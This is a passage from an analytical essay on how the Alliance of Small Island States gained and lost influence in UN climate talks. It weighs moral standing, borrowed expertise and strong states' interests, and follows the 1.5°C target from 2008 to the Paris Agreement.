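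There is little sign that the islands influenced the 5% figure. It lies between the European Union's proposal of a 15% cut by 2010 and the United States' proposal only to return to 1990 levels. The islands' proposal of 20% may have made the European figure look moderate, but that is a guess. The islands did gain a small source of money, since 2% of the proceeds from the Clean Development Mechanism went to help vulnerable countries adapt.

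Betzold's overall verdict seems fair, but she judges the islands' results against their power, which is a low standard. They won recognition and seats. On emissions, they won the form of a treaty but not the size of cuts they wanted, and they won almost nothing on insurance. Borrowed power seems to have helped the islands most when their demands required the least of strong states.

### Lawyers, scientists and campaigners

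AOSIS members sent 67 delegates to the first COP in 1995, according to Betzold and colleagues, or about two per attending country. Delegations that small could hardly spare anyone to draft treaty text. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), a group of lawyers in London, made up for part of this shortage. Its lawyers advised the islands from the early years and sometimes sat on their delegations, which gave the lawyers access to meetings closed to observers.

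A specialist lawyer knows which rule sets the deadline for a draft protocol and how to turn "rich countries should pay" into an article specifying who pays, how much and to whom. For example, few Pacific foreign ministries had any reason to know how a European treaty divided the cost of a nuclear accident, but that precedent let the islands present their insurance plan as an extension of something rich countries had already accepted.

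*Insurance mechanisms for SIDS to address the impacts of climate change* (Mace, 2007) shows the same kind of help 15 years later. M. J. Mace, a FIELD lawyer, told a UN expert meeting in Jamaica that people were using "insurance" for two different things. One was ordinary cover against storms and floods, which islanders could not get or afford. The other was a fund for the direct effects of sea-level rise, such as lost land. Without this distinction, a donor could offer the islands cheaper storm insurance and say that it had met their demand. By making it, Mace kept the claim for sea-level rise, which was older and more expensive, on the agenda.

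The islands borrowed authority from scientists. The target in the AOSIS draft, a 20% cut by 2005, closely followed one that scientists and officials had recommended at a 1988 conference in Toronto, so a government that called the draft extreme had to explain why it disagreed with them. Before the Paris Agreement, the islands drew similar support from a UN expert review of the 2°C limit and from richer allies in the High Ambition Coalition.

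Some of the borrowed experts became the islands' public faces. Robert Van Lierop, who chaired AOSIS in its first years as Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, was a lawyer and film-maker from New York. Tuvalu's chief negotiator, Ian Fry, was an Australian who had campaigned for Greenpeace. Betzold and colleagues note that the most active island countries tended to be those that invited outside experts onto their delegations. They count among these experts Kevin Conrad, who told the United States in Bali to lead or get out of the way. Papua New Guinea had recruited Conrad, a skilled speaker, so this apparent triumph of moral pressure also relied on outside expertise.

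The fight over forests suggests that the islands' positions owed more to their governments' own interests than to outside advisers. Papua New Guinea has large forests and wanted companies and rich countries to pay for protecting them through carbon markets, and Conrad argued for this. Tuvalu has hardly any forest and a great deal to lose if forest credits let polluters avoid cutting their own emissions, and Fry argued against them. Each man's views matched the geography of the country he spoke for, which would be a strange coincidence if outside experts had been running the islands' policy. A critic could still say that campaigners had found a few small governments willing to let them speak and vote in their name. There may be some truth in this, since an adviser who knows the file better than the minister can do a lot to shape a position.

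### How unity wears out

Members of a coalition borrow power from one another. They share the work, and a demand from 39 governments is harder to ignore than a demand from one. In return, each government accepts a common position that may differ from what it wants. The compromise is small when members want similar things and grows as the agenda reaches subjects on which they disagree.

A longer agenda can also help a coalition hold together. If Singapore cares about shipping and Tuvalu about adaptation, each can give way on what matters less to it. Large, mixed coalitions such as the Group of 77 may survive partly through such trades. In theory, the growth of the climate talks could have either strengthened or weakened AOSIS.

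Betzold and colleagues collected 176 written submissions that AOSIS or its members had made since 1995 and counted keywords on each subject. They then compared how many of the references came from the alliance as a whole with how many came from members writing alone or with other countries.

| Period | References to cutting emissions that came from AOSIS as a group | References to adaptation that came from AOSIS as a group |
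|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Between 2001 and 2005, only four of the alliance's members submitted their own views on cutting emissions. In the following period 23 did, and Tuvalu alone referred to the subject more often than the alliance did. Part of the reason may be that the islands now had enough people to act alone. They sent 638 delegates to Copenhagen in 2009, an average of 16 per country, and Papua New Guinea sent 82.

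A country can write on its own and still agree with its partners, so Betzold and colleagues also read what the submissions proposed. On emissions and adaptation, members mostly repeated or extended the common position. AOSIS wanted industrial countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020, most members that named a figure asked for the same, and the Maldives asked for 45%. Two dozen separate submissions with the same message may even put more pressure on other governments than one.

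The islands came to disagree about forests. Around 2000, AOSIS had a common and strict line on how far countries could count forests toward their targets. From 2009 it made no group submission on those rules, and it never made one on paying developing countries to stop deforestation. Belize, Guyana, Papua New Guinea, Suriname and several others broadly favoured carbon markets, while Tuvalu opposed them. The islands also disagreed about transport. Singapore, which has one of the world's busiest ports, wanted the UN's shipping and aviation agencies to take the lead on those emissions, but Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the climate talks to guide those agencies.

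The most serious quarrel followed Copenhagen. Barbados, Belize, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Singapore wanted to use parts of the Copenhagen Accord in later negotiations. Cuba and Tuvalu rejected it, and Tuvalu called it "fundamentally flawed". One delegate told the researchers that some members might have felt betrayed when others signed up to the accord, but that the alliance had to move on and stay firm on its main goals.

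Betzold and colleagues concluded that AOSIS was still a tightly coordinated alliance. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they relied on public documents and open sessions, and coalitions hide their worst disputes. Their interviews better show why members stayed together. One delegate said, "we can't fight amongst ourselves, because we are not the enemy." A Samoan delegate explained that his country gave Tuvalu room to speak because "people will listen more to Tuvalu than to us." In this way, less endangered members lend their influence to the most endangered one, which then speaks with 38 governments behind it.

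ODI's *Geopolitical competition, bilateral aid and the collective interests of SIDS* examines how the rivalry between China and the United States now puts a different kind of strain on the islands' common interests. A government that can get a good offer of aid from Beijing or Washington has less need of its partners. The alliance's loose structure may help it cope. Participants in a meeting described in Inter-American Dialogue's *New currents in climate diplomacy* thought AOSIS's informality had kept it agile and let it move into subjects beyond the climate talks. But informality also means that no rule stops a member from making its own deal.

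### Whether groups change what their members say

AOSIS may create agreement by bringing its members' positions closer together, or it may only give staff and numbers to countries that already agree.

Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen compared 959 speeches that 169 countries gave at the yearly conferences from 2010 to 2016 in *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*. They used software to turn each country's speeches into a list of numbers, based on which words appear in which contexts, and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of countries. Speeches by two AOSIS members were about a quarter of a standard deviation more alike than average. Once the researchers controlled for distance, language, income, climate risk, military treaties, voting at the UN and whether countries counted as industrialised, the difference fell to roughly zero. Most groups whose members had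 similar incomes, such as the Least Developed Countries, still showed a clear effect.

In their speeches in those years, Tuvalu used the word "vulnerability" 12 times and Singapore never used it. This suggests that shared membership of AOSIS does not make governments talk alike.

The alliance may still have an effect, for two reasons. The calculation with all the controls covers 9,591 pairs of countries instead of 13,366, so the missing countries may account for some of the drop. More importantly, these are speeches by ministers and heads of government, who choose subjects with voters at home in mind. AOSIS does its joint work in the negotiating rooms, where Singapore's officials can support a common text even if its speech ignores vulnerability.

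Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, looked at the written positions of a different group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which includes China, India and Saudi Arabia as well as poorer countries such as Bolivia and Sudan. Castro sorted 222 submissions from 2013 to 2018 into 30 topics. China and India wrote the most, although she had expected the strong members to dominate the group and the weak ones to write more on their own. Sri Lanka made 36 submissions in the six years before the group formed and five in the six years after, and seems to have left much of the work to the coalition. But the group made no submission on forests, and Bolivia was left to promote its own plan with little support.

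Castro warns that countries tend to join groups they already agree with, so it is very hard to tell influence from selection. Countries also leave when they stop agreeing, as the Philippines did in 2014 when it left the Like-Minded group to lead a forum of vulnerable countries that wanted stronger action. Neither study can show what AOSIS members would have demanded without AOSIS. Most likely, a shared danger brought the islands together and regular coordination then produced agreed texts, but only on subjects where their interests did not conflict.

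### Why anyone lends to the islands

The main objection to Betzold's account is that almost any weak group could do the same things. Every party to the climate talks can object to a text, join a coalition and take free advice. Other poor countries in the Group of 77 have had the same procedural rights but have often struggled to influence the talks. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* lists Oxfam, the Third World Network and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, among the organisations that have helped small states with strategy in trade negotiations. If expertise and procedure were enough, many weak groups should have done as well as AOSIS.

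Those who credit the islands' moral standing can reply that the islands attracted more and better help because their cause was so strong. Lawyers and scientists who work for little money can choose whom they work for, and a country that may become uninhabitable is an obvious choice. The Samoan delegate's remark about Tuvalu fits this argument, since he saw that an audience pays more attention to the country in greater danger. The comparison with trade talks also fits. Many of the same small states take part in both, with similarly small delegations and outside help, but Floriánová found that the islands' power was specific to climate change, where their moral claim is strongest.

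This comparison controls for many differences, but not all. The islands organised before there was a climate treaty, so they could help write the rules. Campaigners had also put far more effort into climate change than into tariffs on fish. Some of the weak groups that achieved less had no joint strategy, so early organisation and unity may explain part of the apparent effect of a moving story.

The islands' backers also had their own aims. Greenpeace wanted large emissions cuts whether or not Tuvalu survived, and the European Union wanted other rich countries to accept targets like its own. The islands were useful to both because they could ask for more than either and were hard to accuse of greed. On this view, moral standing made the islands attractive partners, but they could borrow power only for aims their backers shared.

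The insurance pool is the best test of this in the early record. The same lawyers and scientists backed it as backed the islands' other demands, and the moral case was at its strongest because the islands were asking polluters to pay for damage they had caused. But the islands needed the support of the governments that would have had to pay, and they could not borrow the power to make those governments do so.

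## The case that strong states decide when weak states are heard

The third explanation holds that strong states decided the islands' successes as well as their failures, such as the insurance pool. They listened to weak states when listening required little sacrifice, served their own purposes or pleased voters at home.

### How strong states hand out moral authority

Federica Genovese, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, builds a theory of this kind in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations*. She argues against the idea that weak countries draw power from "coordinated salience", where salience means how much an issue matters to a government. Climate change matters more to Tuvalu than to almost any other country, and Tuvalu has 38 partners in AOSIS. According to the idea Genovese disputes, a group like that might wear down governments for which the climate is one problem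 among many.

But caring a great deal can also weaken a negotiator. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, suggests that a country whose future is at stake may be hard to ignore and able to claim moral authority, but may also be desperate enough to accept a bad deal. Research on bargaining in the European Union has found that governments did worse on issues they treated as urgent.

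In Genovese's theory, the islands' authority comes from strong states. People in rich countries already argue about global justice, such as what the rich owe the poor or who should pay for pollution, and the islands' vulnerability becomes part of that argument. Leaders who want to satisfy these people then have a reason to make concessions at the talks. A German minister, for instance, gains little from Tuvalu's gratitude but may gain considerable support from German voters who think their country should make up for its past emissions.

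Moral claims still matter here, but they work only where a strong state's leaders have an audience that cares. The theory also suggests why danger alone earns so little. Chad is among the countries most vulnerable to climate change, yet few voters in rich countries could name its climate demands. (Chad also has no alliance quite like AOSIS, so Betzold could explain its obscurity too.)

Genovese tested the theory with countries' position papers, the texts the conferences adopted, press and NGO statements made during the talks, and a few measures of climate risk. Comparing the position papers with the adopted texts can show how much of what it asked for a country received. The statements can show which countries outsiders were paying attention to, and the risk measures help separate attention from actual danger. However, such data cannot directly show why a leader gave way, and a country may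 get what it asked for because stronger countries already wanted the same thing.

In earlier work, Genovese (2013) gave weak states more of the credit, a view close to the one she later criticised. She collected countries' positions on more than 30 issues between 2001 and 2011. She concluded that poor countries with moderate views did best by joining the majority, while vulnerable countries that cared strongly about an issue did better by taking extreme positions, which pulled the outcome toward them.

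### Who gets what they ask for

Weiler's study is a useful check because he measured power and vulnerability separately. He interviewed delegates and coded their statements between September 2009 and August 2010 to find each country's position on eight issues, such as emission targets. He then measured how far each position was from the Cancún Agreements, which governments adopted in December 2010, and gave more weight to the issues that mattered most to each country.

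Countries with larger economies ended up closer to what they wanted, as the third explanation predicts. But so did countries more vulnerable to climate change. Countries with extreme positions or a large share of the world's emissions ended up further away. The United States and China have huge economies but also huge emissions, so Weiler suggests they may have less influence on the talks than people think.

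His results imply that the islands' vulnerability and low emissions should have helped them, while their tiny economies and a demand as ambitious as 1.5°C should have hurt them. His finding on extreme positions conflicts with Genovese's from 2013, though he studied one round of talks and she covered a decade.

The advantage for vulnerable countries is evidence against a crude version of the third explanation, in which only wealth counts, but the source of that advantage is unclear. Other governments may have felt bound by the islands' claim, the islands may have had better help, or leaders of strong states may have chosen to be generous. Weiler adds that a country's position can be close to the outcome by luck, and that he assumed countries' positions stayed the same before and after Copenhagen. He also did not count side payments, so a country that lost in the climate talks might have received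 something elsewhere.

### What aid can buy

The 2009 Copenhagen Accord offered such payments, promising poorer countries about $30 billion over three years. The conference had only taken note of the accord rather than adopting it, so its backers still needed governments to sign up. US diplomatic cables later published by WikiLeaks show what some of those backers were considering.

In February 2010, the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, told the American negotiator Jonathan Pershing that the AOSIS countries "could be our best allies" because they needed financing, according to Common Dreams' *WikiLeaks cables reveal how US manipulated climate accord* (2010). Democracy Now!'s *Cancun Climate Change and WikiLeaks* (2010) describes another cable, in which a Maldivian diplomat asked for $50 million for projects to protect his country from the sea. He argued that real help from the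 larger economies would show other countries the "advantages to be gained by compliance". Pershing encouraged him to send examples and costs, which would make American aid more likely.

Hedegaard also spoke of working around "unhelpful" countries such as Venezuela and Bolivia. In April 2010 the United States confirmed that it was withholding climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, both of which had opposed the accord. The sums were only a few million dollars, but other aid recipients almost certainly understood that opposing the accord could cost them aid.

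This is good evidence that donors were willing to reward and punish countries for their positions, but weaker evidence that money changed any island's position. The Maldives already supported the accord and was trying to get paid for it, while Tuvalu, which is poorer, kept rejecting it.

Broader aid patterns look less like payment for loyalty. A policy brief from the Australian National University (ANU 2017) examined the money that donors committed to help small islands adapt between 2010 and 2014. Countries received more if they were well governed, had larger populations or had lower incomes per person. More vulnerable islands received more under some measures of vulnerability but not others. These are ordinary reasons for giving aid. But a handful of donors provided most of the money, so an island that offended one of them had few others to turn to.

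Rich states had another reason to want the islands on their side. They were trying to get China and India to limit their emissions and let outsiders check the results. When the United States asks for this, China can answer that Americans caused most of the problem. That answer is much less persuasive when Grenada asks. In Copenhagen, Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, offered to help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 if the major economies accepted such checks. Her offer gave any poor country that wanted the money a reason to put pressure on China.

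The islands had their own reasons to press China, as they later did beside the EU in Paris, because they cannot survive on American and European cuts alone. But under the third explanation, rich states could choose which of the islands' demands to amplify, and they had much more reason to repeat the call for Chinese cuts than the call for compensation.

Aid may now be changing which countries the islands are willing to press. *Small island states rate China as top development partner as West cuts* (George 2026) reports on an ODI survey of officials from 29 small island developing states. Overall, they valued China most among donor governments. The United States was meanwhile cutting its aid and turning away from climate change. Competition between donors gives an island some leverage, since it can threaten to turn to another donor. But a government that depends on Chinese money may also be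 reluctant to criticise China over coal.

### Who can be in the room

Money also affects how many delegates a country can send. Lefstad and Paavola (2023), in *The evolution of climate justice claims in global climate change negotiations*, argue that the talks reproduce the inequalities they are supposed to address. They coded what governments and campaigners said about justice at four conferences: Copenhagen in 2009, Warsaw in 2013, Paris in 2015 and Katowice in 2018. A Lund University press release gives the number of conferences as fifteen. China sent 233 delegates to Copenhagen and the United States sent 194. Chad sent ten and Haiti, an AOSIS member, sent seven, too few to cover the parallel meetings.

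*Which countries send more delegates to climate change conferences* finds that, from 1995 to 2015, countries with more resources and countries with a larger stake in fossil fuels sent larger delegations. Delegation size was only weakly linked to a country's vulnerability to climate change. Countries also sent fewer people when the conference was far away, which is a constant problem for the Pacific. A UN trust fund pays for some delegates from poor countries, but it relies on voluntary donations, so even their attendance depends partly on richer governments.

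Delegation size alone doesn't explain what happened to the islands. Betzold and colleagues counted 638 delegates from AOSIS members in Copenhagen, about 200 more than China and the United States sent between them, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. But a large delegation was of little use because a small group of leaders settled the accord in a separate meeting. Lefstad and Paavola note that the other governments then had an hour to read it.

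Lefstad and Paavola describe two objections that show how much a country's size matters. In Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea complained that consensus produced lowest-common-denominator agreements, and it proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority. The conference president took note and moved on. In Paris, the United States made clear that it would not accept an agreement with justice claims in its legally binding part. The final text mentions "climate justice" only in the preamble, as a concept important "for some". Both countries had the same formal rights, but a climate treaty would have lost much more of its value without the United States than without Papua New Guinea.

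Lefstad and Paavola sort the parties into four camps. AOSIS belongs to the "Radicals", who want deep change. Saudi Arabia and other "Opportunists" stress the past emissions of rich countries to avoid limits on their own emissions. The United States leads the "Evaders", who resist any talk of justice. The EU is among the "Hypocrites", because it uses the islands' moral language but prefers markets and private finance to paying directly.

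The study builds much of its conclusion into its category labels. It also relies on English-language records of what people said, which can't show their private motives. Its claim that objections from AOSIS achieve nothing is too strong, since it also credits the alliance with first proposing the idea behind the loss and damage mechanism that governments created in Warsaw. But its main observation, that outcomes lag behind the language of justice, fits the islands' early record.

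### Where the three explanations disagree

All three explanations can account for a year in which the islands do well. They differ more about when the islands should do badly.

| | Moral standing | Borrowed power | Strong states' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The islands gain influence when | Their danger and their lack of blame become plainer | They find better allies, experts and procedures | Leaders or voters in strong states care about global justice, or need the islands' support |
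| They lose influence when | Others come to doubt their claim or their sincerity | Their alliance splits or their helpers leave | Strong states turn away |
| If the sea rises while a strong state turns away | Influence should hold or grow | Influence should hold if other allies step in | Influence should fall |
| Demands most likely to succeed | The most clearly just, even if costly | Those that allies share | Those that cost strong states little or serve their aims |

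The third row is the best test, because only the last explanation clearly predicts a decline while the threat is growing. Something like this happened between 2015 and 2018. In Paris, the United States under Barack Obama accepted the 1.5°C aim, and governments asked the IPCC to report on it. The report strengthened the islands' case by showing how much worse 2°C would be for reefs and coasts. The islands were making the same demand with much the same help, but Donald Trump was now president, and the United States was among the countries that refused to "welcome" the report in Katowice. The final decision welcomed only its "timely completion".

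Genovese's theory predicts this, but the case isn't clear-cut evidence for it. Russia, Saudi Arabia or Kuwait could have objected without American help. The 1.5°C aim also stayed in the treaty despite the setback. A stronger test would need several such changes of government, in both directions, and a measure of what the islands won each time.

The evidence from aid is mixed. Support for small islands faltered in 2022 although global aid reached a record $287 billion, according to the United Nations' *Aid to small islands falls even as temperatures rise*. But the islands made progress in the negotiations that year, when governments agreed to set up a loss and damage fund.

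Bishop and colleagues describe a slower version of the same dependence. They argue that small islands have done well because the international order since 1945 has been "permissive", meaning that it treats states as equals, discourages interference and recognises a right to development. Tuvalu, with about 11,000 people and no army, has the same vote as China in the UN General Assembly. Powerful states largely sustained that order, and it has become harsher for small islands since the mid-2010s. If Bishop and colleagues are right, the islands could lose influence even if no government turned against them in particular.

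In *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published in February 2026, Genovese explains why strong states might turn away from climate action. She argues that climate policy has moved from technical talks into mass politics. Fossil fuel producers have fought ambitious targets, voters in economically vulnerable regions have grown uneasy about climate agreements, and populist leaders have threatened to leave the Paris Agreement or, like Trump, left it. According to her earlier theory, this should hurt the islands, because leaders now hear more from citizens who fear the costs of climate policy.

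Her recent account also creates a problem for that theory, because she writes that climate politics had little public appeal until the mid-2010s. If so, public arguments about justice can hardly explain why governments recognised the islands as a special case in 1992. The audience then must have been much smaller, perhaps the ministers, officials, campaigners and journalists who followed the talks. These are mostly the people Betzold says the islands borrowed power from.

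### Who made the audience care

Defenders of the islands' influence can reply that islanders prompted people in rich countries to worry about places like Tuvalu, so they deserve some of the credit if a minister gives way because voters care. Gayoom gave his 1987 speeches before there were any climate talks at which strong states could make concessions. Bishop and colleagues recall that AOSIS helped to create the label "small island developing states" and then spread it assertively through the UN. By the mid-2010s, many international organisations had staff and programmes devoted to such states.

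This weakens the claim that strong states simply hand out moral authority, but it doesn't fully support the first explanation either. The islands have told much the same story for almost four decades, yet the response has varied widely from one government to the next. They can offer a reason to care, but they have no control over when other issues will decide an American or European election.

The islands also don't fully control which story catches on. Farbotko complained that outsiders preferred the version in which Tuvalu drowns. To find out who was leading whom, a researcher would have to check whether concern in rich countries rose before or after the islands' campaigns, and whether the islands changed their demands to suit what those countries already wanted to hear.

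## How "1.5 to stay alive" became a limit in the Paris Agreement

The islands never got their insurance pool, but they did get a treaty to include another demand that large emitters disliked, a 1.5°C limit on warming. They began asking for it in 2008, failed to get it in Copenhagen in 2009 and got it into the Paris Agreement in 2015. The danger they faced and their lack of blame for it hardly changed in those years, so something else must explain why they did so much better in Paris.

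### Where the two numbers came from

Most governments that had a temperature goal in 2008 had chosen 2°C. The economist William Nordhaus had used the figure in the 1970s as a rough marker for comparing policies. By 1990, according to The Conversation, scientists were warning that the risk of extensive and unpredictable damage would rise quickly above 2°C. The European Union adopted it as a maximum in 1996, and the leaders of the largest economies, including China and India, endorsed it in July 2009, but none of them had based it on what a low-lying island could survive.

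In 2008, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) commissioned scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany to study the effects of 2°C of warming, according to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. A former negotiator for Tuvalu recalled that the study clearly showed warming above 2°C would be disastrous for his country. AOSIS took its lower figure of 1.5°C to the climate conference in Poznań, Poland, that December. The first version of the slogan, "1.5 to survive", was used there, according to Fletcher and Hare's *Why 1.5C matters*. James Fletcher later became St Lucia's environment minister and Bill Hare his science adviser, so they tell this history as participants.

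By September 2009, the alliance's chair, Dessima Williams of Grenada, was calling "1.5 to stay alive" the islands' mantra. An AOSIS press release printed by the Solomon Times (2009) paired the slogan with a target of 350 parts per million (ppm) for greenhouse gases in the air, with gases other than carbon dioxide converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Many industrialised countries were aiming for 450 ppm. Carbon dioxide alone had already reached about 387 ppm, so the islands were asking the world to lower the concentration, which is much harder than slowing its rise.

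The press release quoted two supporters, IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri and the British economist Nicholas Stern. In the quotations, both spoke of moving towards 350 ppm, but neither mentioned a 1.5°C treaty limit. The World Council of Churches had endorsed the limit itself. The Least Developed Countries, the UN's group of the poorest states, had also endorsed it, which brought the number of governments behind it to about 80.

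The campaign also had a Caribbean song. Supporters handed out badges, T-shirts and stickers at a Commonwealth summit in November and again in Copenhagen, according to *Hot from the '1.5 to survive' camp at COP15* (2009), a blog post from DFID, the British government's aid department. On 15 December, Caribbean governments held a side event, a public meeting outside the negotiations, with the leaders of Guyana, St Lucia and Belize. They presented new projections of how 1.5°C and 2°C of warming would affect the region's reefs, water and farming. The DFID post was enthusiastic about the campaign, even though Britain was negotiating for 2°C as part of the EU.

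### What the slogan does

Climate change harms an island through many separate losses, such as a well that turns salty or a road that floods more often. Diplomats cannot negotiate over each loss, but they can write a temperature limit into a treaty. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin argued in *2°C* (2011) that the older 2°C goal had been useful because it made a global, long-term problem understandable to policymakers while leaving room for uncertainty. The islands' 1.5°C limit had the same advantages.

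The figure of 350 ppm was less useful than the temperature limit. Its meaning depends on which gases one counts, and scientists keep revising their estimates of how much warming a given concentration will cause. The temperature limit can stay the same through these revisions. By 2015, the islands' main demands included 1.5°C but not 350 ppm.

The words "to stay alive" made it harder for negotiators to settle on a limit between 1.5°C and 2°C, as they normally would. If a country needs 1.5°C to survive, a compromise at 1.75°C means agreeing to its loss. The slogan also gave other countries a reason to join the call for 1.5°C. Land warms faster than the ocean, and campaigners argued that average global warming of 2°C would mean 3°C or more in much of Africa, so African governments could say that their people's survival was at stake too.

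The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" suggests a sharper line between safety and disaster than scientists have found. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* explains that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can stop governments from leaving the work to others, but only if they believe that scientists know where the threshold is. The slogan also becomes awkward once the world is about to pass 1.5°C.

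### Tuvalu splits the developing countries

On the first day in Copenhagen, Grenada said on behalf of AOSIS that any agreement had to keep warming below 1.5°C and greenhouse gases to 350 ppm. Australia, speaking for a group of rich countries outside the EU, supported 2°C, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

Two days later, Tuvalu asked the conference to discuss its draft for a second binding treaty. Tuvalu wanted to extend the Kyoto Protocol and use the new treaty to cover the countries without Kyoto targets. It told the conference that "our survival is contingent on these numbers", according to Chee (2009), *COP 15 meeting suspended to resolve differences on legal outcome*.

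Tuvalu asked for a contact group, an open meeting in which all governments can work on a text. AOSIS and several African countries, including Senegal, Sierra Leone and Togo, supported this. India called new treaties premature. China, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Venezuela and others also objected to the proposal or to discussing it in a contact group. The president needed consensus to set up the group, so she could offer only private consultations. In response, Tuvalu asked her to suspend the session.

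The opponents had a serious argument against a contact group, which would have had to consider all five draft treaties together, including those from Australia, Japan and the United States. Several developing countries feared that rich countries would use the discussion to replace Kyoto with an agreement that required less of the rich and more of everyone else. Venezuela said it shared Tuvalu's sense of urgency but asked how a new group would affect the existing talks on Kyoto. China said it fully sympathized with some of the proposals but doubted the intentions behind others.

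China and India also had a more basic reason to resist 1.5°C. Rich countries had already emitted most of the carbon dioxide that such a limit allowed. Unless governments agreed how to divide the rest, much of the additional cut in emissions would fall on countries whose economies were still growing quickly.

Chee notes that developed countries stayed silent during the argument over the contact group. They had little reason to interrupt, because for once poor countries were pressing China and India in public. Campaigners took Tuvalu's side, and Climate Action Network's *A bold move in dark times* (2009) describes roars of applause in the hallways when Tuvalu's delegation returned that afternoon. Tuvalu had a very strong moral case and strong outside support, but it did not get even a formal discussion.

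### How the number survived the last night

In the final two days of the summit, a group of 25 to 30 countries drafted the Copenhagen Accord behind closed doors. Huq, Chandani and Anderson (2010) write in *COP 15* that the most vulnerable countries had little to offer, with no money and hardly any emissions to cut, so they appealed to morality. Most of them had very little influence on the text.

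Their alliance then broke down when Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, who was representing Africa, agreed with the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, to drop the 1.5°C demand in return for a promise of funding. According to Huq and colleagues, this split the Least Developed Countries and left only the islands still demanding 1.5°C. The islands had relied on African governments for much of their influence, and they could not match the funding France offered those governments.

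Grenada and the Maldives were among the countries in the room. According to one account that Webster cites, Chinese delegates wanted to remove 1.5°C from the text, and the Maldives' president, Mohamed Nasheed, asked how they could ask his country "to go extinct". The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* recognises "the scientific view" that warming "should be below 2 degrees Celsius". The 1.5°C figure stayed only in the final paragraph, which calls for an assessment by 2015 that would include considering a stronger goal in relation to that temperature rise.

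All three explanations partly fit this outcome. Nasheed's question was a moral appeal, and it seems to have helped when the islands had few allies left. But he could ask it only because he had a seat in the room, and the large emitters promised him they would consider the number later. Grenada told the closing session that it stood by the accord, and the Maldives objected to the missing limit but supported the text.

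### From Cancún to the expert dialogue

In Cancún in 2010, governments turned the promises of the Copenhagen Accord into a formal COP decision. They adopted 2°C as the long-term global goal and agreed to review whether it was adequate, with 1.5°C as a possible replacement. The review would run from 2013 to 2015, ending as governments were due to finish a new treaty. Large emitters had postponed a decision on 1.5°C, but the review gave the islands a deadline, an official place on the agenda and a way to put scientific evidence before negotiators.

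Meanwhile, 2°C grew more popular. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2015), 141 countries had signed up to the Copenhagen Accord. In 2012, the American campaigner Bill McKibben used 2°C to calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit, though he thought the limit far too lenient. His calculation became the basis of a movement to persuade universities and churches to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Campaigners were the islands' natural allies, but they had a practical reason to stop using 1.5°C. They thought it would be easier to hold governments to a goal those governments had accepted than to one they had refused.

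The islands worked on the science instead. In March 2014, governments met in Yokohama to approve the summary of an IPCC report. The draft included a chart of risks growing with temperature, with dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for another line at 1.5°C. Tuvalu, Jamaica, Dominica, Cuba and Mali supported the request, as did France and later Germany. Other governments objected that adding the line would amount to prescribing policy. In the end, the governments approved the chart without any of the lines.

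The scientific part of the review, called the structured expert dialogue, brought more than 70 experts together with government delegates. In one session, delegates quoted a sentence from the IPCC's report, with its page number, and asked the scientist who wrote it to confirm it. They already knew the answer but wanted it in the official record. Singapore used a question to establish that some risks that looked moderate as a global average were already catastrophic in its region. The islands could not match the large emitters' money, but they could borrow power from the world's leading scientists by getting them to make the islands' case under questioning.

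The dialogue's final report gave the islands only part of what they wanted. It conceded that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, because governments had spent years asking about 2°C and few researchers had studied the lower limit separately. But it rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail below which everyone would be safe. Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015) explains that the report instead proposed treating the goal as a "defence line". Governments would aim to stay well below this line, because they cannot predict exactly how much warming their emissions will cause. A plan with an even chance of staying below 2°C would fail half the time. Climate Analytics calculated that a plan with more than an 85% chance of staying below 2°C would also have at least an even chance of bringing warming below 1.5°C by 2100.

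Hare co-founded Climate Analytics, and it has long advised the islands, so it is not a neutral commentator. But its argument gave cautious governments a reason to aim for about 1.5°C even if they cared only about avoiding 2°C. They could accept the islands' limit without saying that anyone's survival depended on it.

### The number returns in Paris

In September 2015, Pacific leaders called for a 1.5°C limit on warming in a declaration signed in Suva, and in October Caribbean governments relaunched the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" in St Lucia with a well-known local poet. The draft treaty of 20 October offered three options for the limit: below 2°C, below 2°C or 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. Negotiators had added the third only that month, according to Common Dreams.

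The Paris conference was also supposed to settle what the review had concluded. Saudi Arabia and India opposed endorsing the experts' findings and, according to a headline linked in Webster's article, quashed the study. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, call the review's course through the Paris talks "convoluted". Opponents could point out that the UNFCCC's *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released* (2015) had described the findings as the views of experts and governments, which did not take precedence over the IPCC's report. The conference finally took note of the dialogue and used the temperature goal that ministers had negotiated for the treaty as the review's conclusion.

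Benjamin and Thomas still attribute the 1.5°C goal mainly to the expert dialogue. The dialogue cannot have compelled anyone, because governments that disliked its findings kept them from becoming a standalone formal conclusion. It probably mattered most to governments in the middle. In 2009 they could dismiss 1.5°C as unrealistic, but by 2015 a minister who did so had to explain why the UN's own review was wrong.

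By then, 106 countries supported the limit, according to Webster. RenewEconomy's *How 1.5 became the most important number at the Paris climate talks* reports that many industrialised countries surprised the conference with a "new-found fondness" for it. Canada's new government was among those that announced support. Fletcher and Hare recall strong backing from the French presidency, which asked St Lucia to help lead a crucial part of the final talks.

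### Tony de Brum and the High Ambition Coalition

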